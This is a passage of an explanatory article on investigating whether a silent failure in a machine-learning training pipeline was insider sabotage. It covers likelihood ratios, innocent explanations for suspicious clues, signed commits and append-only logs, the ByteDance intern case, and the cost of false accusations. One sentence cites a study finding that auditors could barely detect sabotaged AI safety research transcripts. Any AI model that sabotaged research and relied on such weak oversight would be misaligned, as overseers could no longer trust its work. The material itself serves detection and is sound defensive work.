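Once investigators know which component failed and when it changed, they can ask more specific questions about intent than whether somebody sabotaged the classifier. For example, if one line of the data-loading script changed on 12 March, they can ask why it changed, who was able to change it, and how those people explain the change.

### Likelihood ratios

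Almost any clue is compatible with sabotage, so compatibility means little. The investigator needs to know how much more probable the clue would be after interference than after an accident. That number is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(clue | interference) / P(clue | accident).

The vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 means the clue is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours an accident.

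The investigator also needs the prior odds, which express how common interference is among failures of this kind. If one such failure in 200 is deliberate, the prior odds are 1 to 199. The investigator then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of each clue to get the final odds.

Suppose the investigator has traced a shortfall to the data-loading script and has two clues. The script contains a change that nobody reviewed and nobody can explain, and the failure shifts whenever the investigators change their approach. All the numbers here are invented:

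| Clue | Probability after interference | Probability after an accident | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained, unreviewed change | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Failure shifts when investigators change approach | 60% | 3% | 20 |

The final odds of interference are 1 × 3 × 20 to 199, or 60 to 199, which is a probability of 60/259, about 23%. The clues have made interference more than 40 times as probable as it was at the start, but an accident is still over three times as likely as interference.

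### How fragile the answer is

The prior is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. Suppose a company set the prior odds at 1 to 199 after investigating 400 failures and finding that two were deliberate. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 1.8%, which puts the final probability between 3.5% and 52%. The count may also be too low, because the company will have recorded any interference it failed to recognise as an accident.

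Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, both among accidents and among deliberate acts. They may not be independent, because engineers who skip reviews may also change several things at once while debugging, which can make an accidental failure shift. Suppose 3% of all accidental failures shift, but 12% of those with an unreviewed change do. Once the investigator has counted the unreviewed change, the ratio for shifting is only 60/12 = 5, and the combined ratio drops from 60 to 15.

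| Share of such failures that are deliberate | Final probability, clues independent | Final probability, clues linked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 200 | 23% | 7% |
| 1 in 50 | 55% | 23% |
| 1 in 20 | 76% | 44% |

If two people suspect a colleague because they heard the same rumour, the investigator should also count their suspicions as one piece of evidence.

The ratio for a clue also depends on which accidents are still possible. The 3% in the example could be an average in which nine accidental faults in ten are steady and seem to shift 1% of the time, while the tenth is intermittent and shifts 21% of the time (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%). If earlier tests have shown that this fault is intermittent, only the 21% applies, and the ratio for shifting drops from 20 to about 3. The prior should then also be restricted to intermittent faults. An investigator who weighs the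 clues before finding the faulty component can easily overstate them.

The absence of a clue is also evidence. Suppose half of the people who interfere try to hide it, and 2% of accidents involve some concealment. A thorough search that finds no concealment then has a ratio of 0.50/0.98, or about 0.5, which would lower the 23% to about 13%. Leaving such results out makes a failure look more likely to be deliberate than it is. So does checking for 30 warning signs and reporting only those that appear, because some will appear by chance.

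### Signs of intent and their innocent explanations

Nobody has published reliable likelihood ratios for silent failures in classifiers, but an investigator can often estimate how common a clue is in ordinary work. Since P(clue | deliberate) is at most 1, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/P(clue | accident).

#### Selective failure

A failure limited to one hospital or one advertiser can be a sign of deliberate degradation, though uneven data and careless annotators produce the same pattern. Comparing the failing cases can help to distinguish these causes. If accuracy fell at every hospital that uses a certain scanner, the scanner is a good explanation. Few technical faults would explain a drop limited to one company's products across all cameras, languages and dates.

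Before looking at the results, the investigator should list the slices that somebody might want to harm, because someone who sees the damaged slice first can nearly always think of a person who would benefit. If 5 of 50 slices are on the list and an accidental fault is equally likely to hit any of the 50, it will hit a listed one 10% of the time. Damage to a listed slice is therefore at most 10 times as likely if the failure was deliberate as if it was accidental.

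Below-chance scores call for the same caution, since swapped label names can cause them.

#### Change in response to debugging

A failure that moves each time investigators get close to it suggests that somebody is watching them, but debugging and chance can produce the same pattern. Adding a line that prints intermediate values can alter the timing of parallel processes, and one of Anthropic's bugs behaved differently when debugging tools were on. Repairing one fault can expose another. Training also involves randomness, so symptoms can come and go between runs.

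An experiment can distinguish a deliberate failure from an accidental one. The investigators plan 20 changes to their approach, pick ten at random, and announce only those to the wider team. An accidental fault should shift about equally often after announced and unannounced changes. If the failure shifts after eight of the ten announced changes and one of the ten unannounced changes, the p-value is about 0.005 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples. The announcements must not affect the machines, for example by prompting honest colleagues to pause their jobs. That risk is another reason to keep the detailed plan within a small group.

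#### Concealment

Signs of concealment, such as a backdated file, a misleading description of a change, or an altered program made to look like the original, can be strong evidence that a failure was deliberate because few accidents produce them. But copying tools often preserve or reset file dates automatically, and developers often write vague descriptions. In the Claude Code episode, an unrelated display change hid a bug from the company's own staff.

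People also hide honest mistakes because they are embarrassed or afraid for their jobs, so it matters when the concealment happened. An engineer who deletes a record after the team has noticed the failure may be covering up a slip. It is harder to explain a change this way if the engineer disguised it while making it, before anything had gone wrong.

#### Missing logs

Logs disappear when disks fill up, machines crash or an automatic rule deletes old files. The investigator can count how often this happens. If logs are missing on 10% of ordinary days, a gap on the day of the change is at most 10 times as likely if someone interfered as if no one did. If only half of the people who interfere would delete the log, the gap is 5 times as likely.

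A log gap that covers only the minutes around the change is more suspicious than a missing day, because a full disk or an expired file would rarely remove so little. The investigator should check whether other logs from the same machine have the same gap and whether another system received a copy of the log.

#### Access and motive

Knowing who had access narrows the list of people who could have made a change, but it does little to show whether the change was deliberate. The engineer who edits the training settings every day has the best opportunity to sabotage them, but also the most chances to mistype one.

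Motive is often weak evidence because many people who did not interfere also had one. If 30% of a team have complained about their share of the computing budget, a complaint has a likelihood ratio of at most about 3.3, even if everyone who ever interfered had complained. An investigator who has already raised the prior because of a bitter dispute in the team should not count the dispute again as evidence.

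#### What people wrote and said

Messages can show why someone caused a failure, which testing the software cannot do. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a criminal case in Beijing in which an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of his company's AI data. The failure was open rather than silent, because it stopped the company's training altogether. The engineer said he thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

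On the prosecutors' account, the deletion was deliberate, but hurting the company was not its aim.

An experienced reader's overall impression deserves little weight without specific clues like these. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research projects from honest ones.

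### What signed records establish

Much of this evidence depends on knowing who changed what and when, but ordinary records are easy to falsify. In Git, for instance, the author's name on a change is plain text that anyone can type, and the date comes from the author's own computer.

A digital signature is harder to forge. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public one. Software uses the private key and a hash of the file to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Comparing hashes reveals that a file has changed, and the signature adds evidence of whose key approved it.

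| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | A particular key signed this exact version of the code and its recorded history | Who was using the key, and why they made the change |
| Signed model | The model's files are the ones that the key holder signed | Whether the model was already faulty |
| Dataset record | Which files a version contains, where they came from and who processed them, if the entries are true | Whether the labels are right |
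| Append-only log | Nobody has altered or removed an earlier entry without leaving a trace | Whether the entries were true and complete when somebody made them |

#### Signed commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. Git can sign a commit with several common kinds of key. Each commit contains hashes of the files and of the previous commit, so a signature on the newest commit also makes any later change to earlier commits detectable. The signature doesn't show that the earlier commits had honest authors.

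The main framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Version 1.2 has separate requirements for source code and for build systems, which turn code into a finished product. At the highest source level, a second trusted person must review each change. At the highest build level, the build system signs a statement of which source it used, with a key that the people whose code it runs can't access. A training job could produce a similar statement of the code, data and settings used to train a set of weights.

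#### Signed models and dataset records

A large model is often split across many files. With the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format, the developer signs a list of every file's hash, so nobody can swap one file unnoticed. The foundation released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that ties a short-lived key to an email address or other login and records the signature in a public log.

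Standards for datasets are less strict about proof. Croissant, a format from MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and structure and can include a hash of each file. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how one thing came from another. In PROV, a relabelled dataset would be an "entity", the relabelling an "activity", and the annotator an "agent". Neither format includes a check that its entries are true, so a team still has to sign the records and store them safely.

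With good records, the investigator could find that a mislabelled scan arrived in a delivery on 3 March, that it was labelled under one annotator's account, and that the label changed on 12 March when a script ran. That would clear the annotator of suspicion and direct attention to the script.

#### Append-only logs

In a simple append-only log, each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

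where H is a cryptographic hash function. If somebody edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved the hash of entry 1,000 beforehand can see that the history no longer matches. If nobody outside the system saved a hash, whoever controls the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the team should regularly send the latest hash to an independent party.

Large public logs arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets a user verify one entry without downloading the rest. Certificate Transparency, which records the security certificates issued to websites, works this way. Its specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, RFC 9162, describes how to prove that an entry is in the log and that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one.

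#### An account is not a purpose

Even perfect records identify an account or a key, not a person. Someone may have stolen the key, two colleagues may share a login, or an automatic coding tool may have made the change under its user's name. Building entry records, a hardware key that requires a touch, or a video call in the same minute as the change may show who was at the keyboard.

These records don't show why someone made the change. An engineer with permission to edit the settings might raise the learning rate, sign the commit, describe the change as an attempt to speed up training, and get a colleague's approval. The record would look the same whether the engineer was mistaken or wanted the run to fail. Signatures therefore work best against outsiders and against insiders who exceed their permissions.

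The records are more useful when fewer people can edit a shared program, because fewer people could have made an unexplained change. An investigator might then have two people to question instead of 40.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance's dispute with a former intern shows how much can remain uncertain after a company has found interference and taken it to court.

#### What the company confirmed

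On 19 October 2024, ByteDance said that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with the training of one of the team's research projects. It said that it had dismissed him in August, and it had also informed his university. Chinese social media users had claimed that the damage came to tens of millions of dollars and that 8,000 graphics processors were involved. According to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected.

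ByteDance did not publish its own estimate of the loss. An industry insider quoted by Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, blamed poor separation of permissions and recommended real-time monitoring for abuse of permissions. The insider added that this takes considerable money and coordination between departments.

An internal notice of 5 November dated the interference to June and July 2024 and gave the motive as dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026).

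#### The lawsuit

ByteDance then sued in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that the court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. The court rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim for wrongful damage and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. 凤凰网科技 also reports that the former intern forfeited his wages, but quotes him describing the 500,000 yuan as equal to his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the wages may be part of that sum.

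The judgment is not public, so it is unclear why the court rejected the larger claim. It may have doubted the size of the loss, the link between the loss and the intern's acts, or something else. The award is therefore not a reliable estimate of the damage.

#### What remains disputed

In an interview released in October 2026, the former intern admitted that he had deliberately interfered with a colleague's work. His admission settles that the interference was intentional, but not its extent or purpose. He said he had acted about five times in roughly ten days, against one colleague whom he accused of mistreating others, and that he had never been short of computing power. He denied affecting anyone else's research.

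A document by former colleagues gives a very different account. It alleges that the interference began in March 2024, lasted four or five months and affected two projects. 凤凰网科技 checked three people who vouched for the document and found that two were joint first authors of the larger project. Those two were in a position to know what happened, but they are also parties to the dispute. 字母榜 notes that no court is known to have upheld the document's accusations.

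The three accounts give the duration as ten days, two months, and four or five months, and they can't all be right. A complete, append-only record of changes could settle the disagreement, but no such record is public.

The best-known allegation is that the intern attended the meetings where his colleagues tried to find the fault. It circulated in anonymous posts in 2024, and Rogelberg reports that one of them accused him of "pretending to be clueless". The former colleagues now repeat the allegation under their own names, but ByteDance's public statement did not confirm it.

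Attending the discussions would be poor evidence of intent on its own. A member of the team would probably attend whether or not he had done anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The document also claims that he used what he heard to adjust the interference, which would be much stronger evidence if dated records showed changes that followed the discussions.

The former colleagues also say that on 30 July 2024 they found altered code on a machine that, according to its login records, only its owner and the intern had used. When the team's leader asked the intern about this, he reportedly said that he had wanted to study the code. This was a believable answer from an intern, and the team set the matter aside for the day. By their account, they changed their minds after a colleague found suspicious code in his personal directory the next day. The login records had linked his account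 to the machine, but that was almost as consistent with an innocent visit as with tampering.

### The cost of a false accusation

A wrong accusation can end a career and make colleagues afraid to report their own mistakes. It can also leave the real fault in place, because people stop looking for it once they have somebody to blame.

How certain an investigator should be depends on these costs. Suppose a false accusation does harm F, and failing to accuse someone who did interfere does harm M. If p is the probability that the person is guilty, accusing them has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. Accusing has the lower cost only if

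p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as missing a deliberate failure, then p, the probability that the failure was deliberate, has to be above 90% to justify an accusation. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 199, the clues would need a combined likelihood ratio of almost 1,800 to reach that threshold. In the example, their combined ratio is 60.

The probability that a particular person is guilty is lower than the probability that anyone interfered. If there is a 23% chance that somebody interfered, and a 60% chance that the culprit, if there was one, was the owner of a certain account, the chance that this owner did it is about 14%. Roughly six of every seven accusations made at that probability would be false.

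A team can protect itself without accusing anyone. It can restore the last good version, copy the logs to a system that its members can't edit, replace the keys, and require a second reviewer for every change. These steps are worth taking even if the cause turns out to be a bug. Before mentioning any suspicion, the investigator can ask everyone who edited the script what each change was for. An honest author may be able to explain the line in a few minutes with a dated message or a test result. If the answers conflict with the records, the next step is to get legal advice and bring in someone from outside the team, because colleagues who have spent weeks looking for the fault are badly placed to judge one another.
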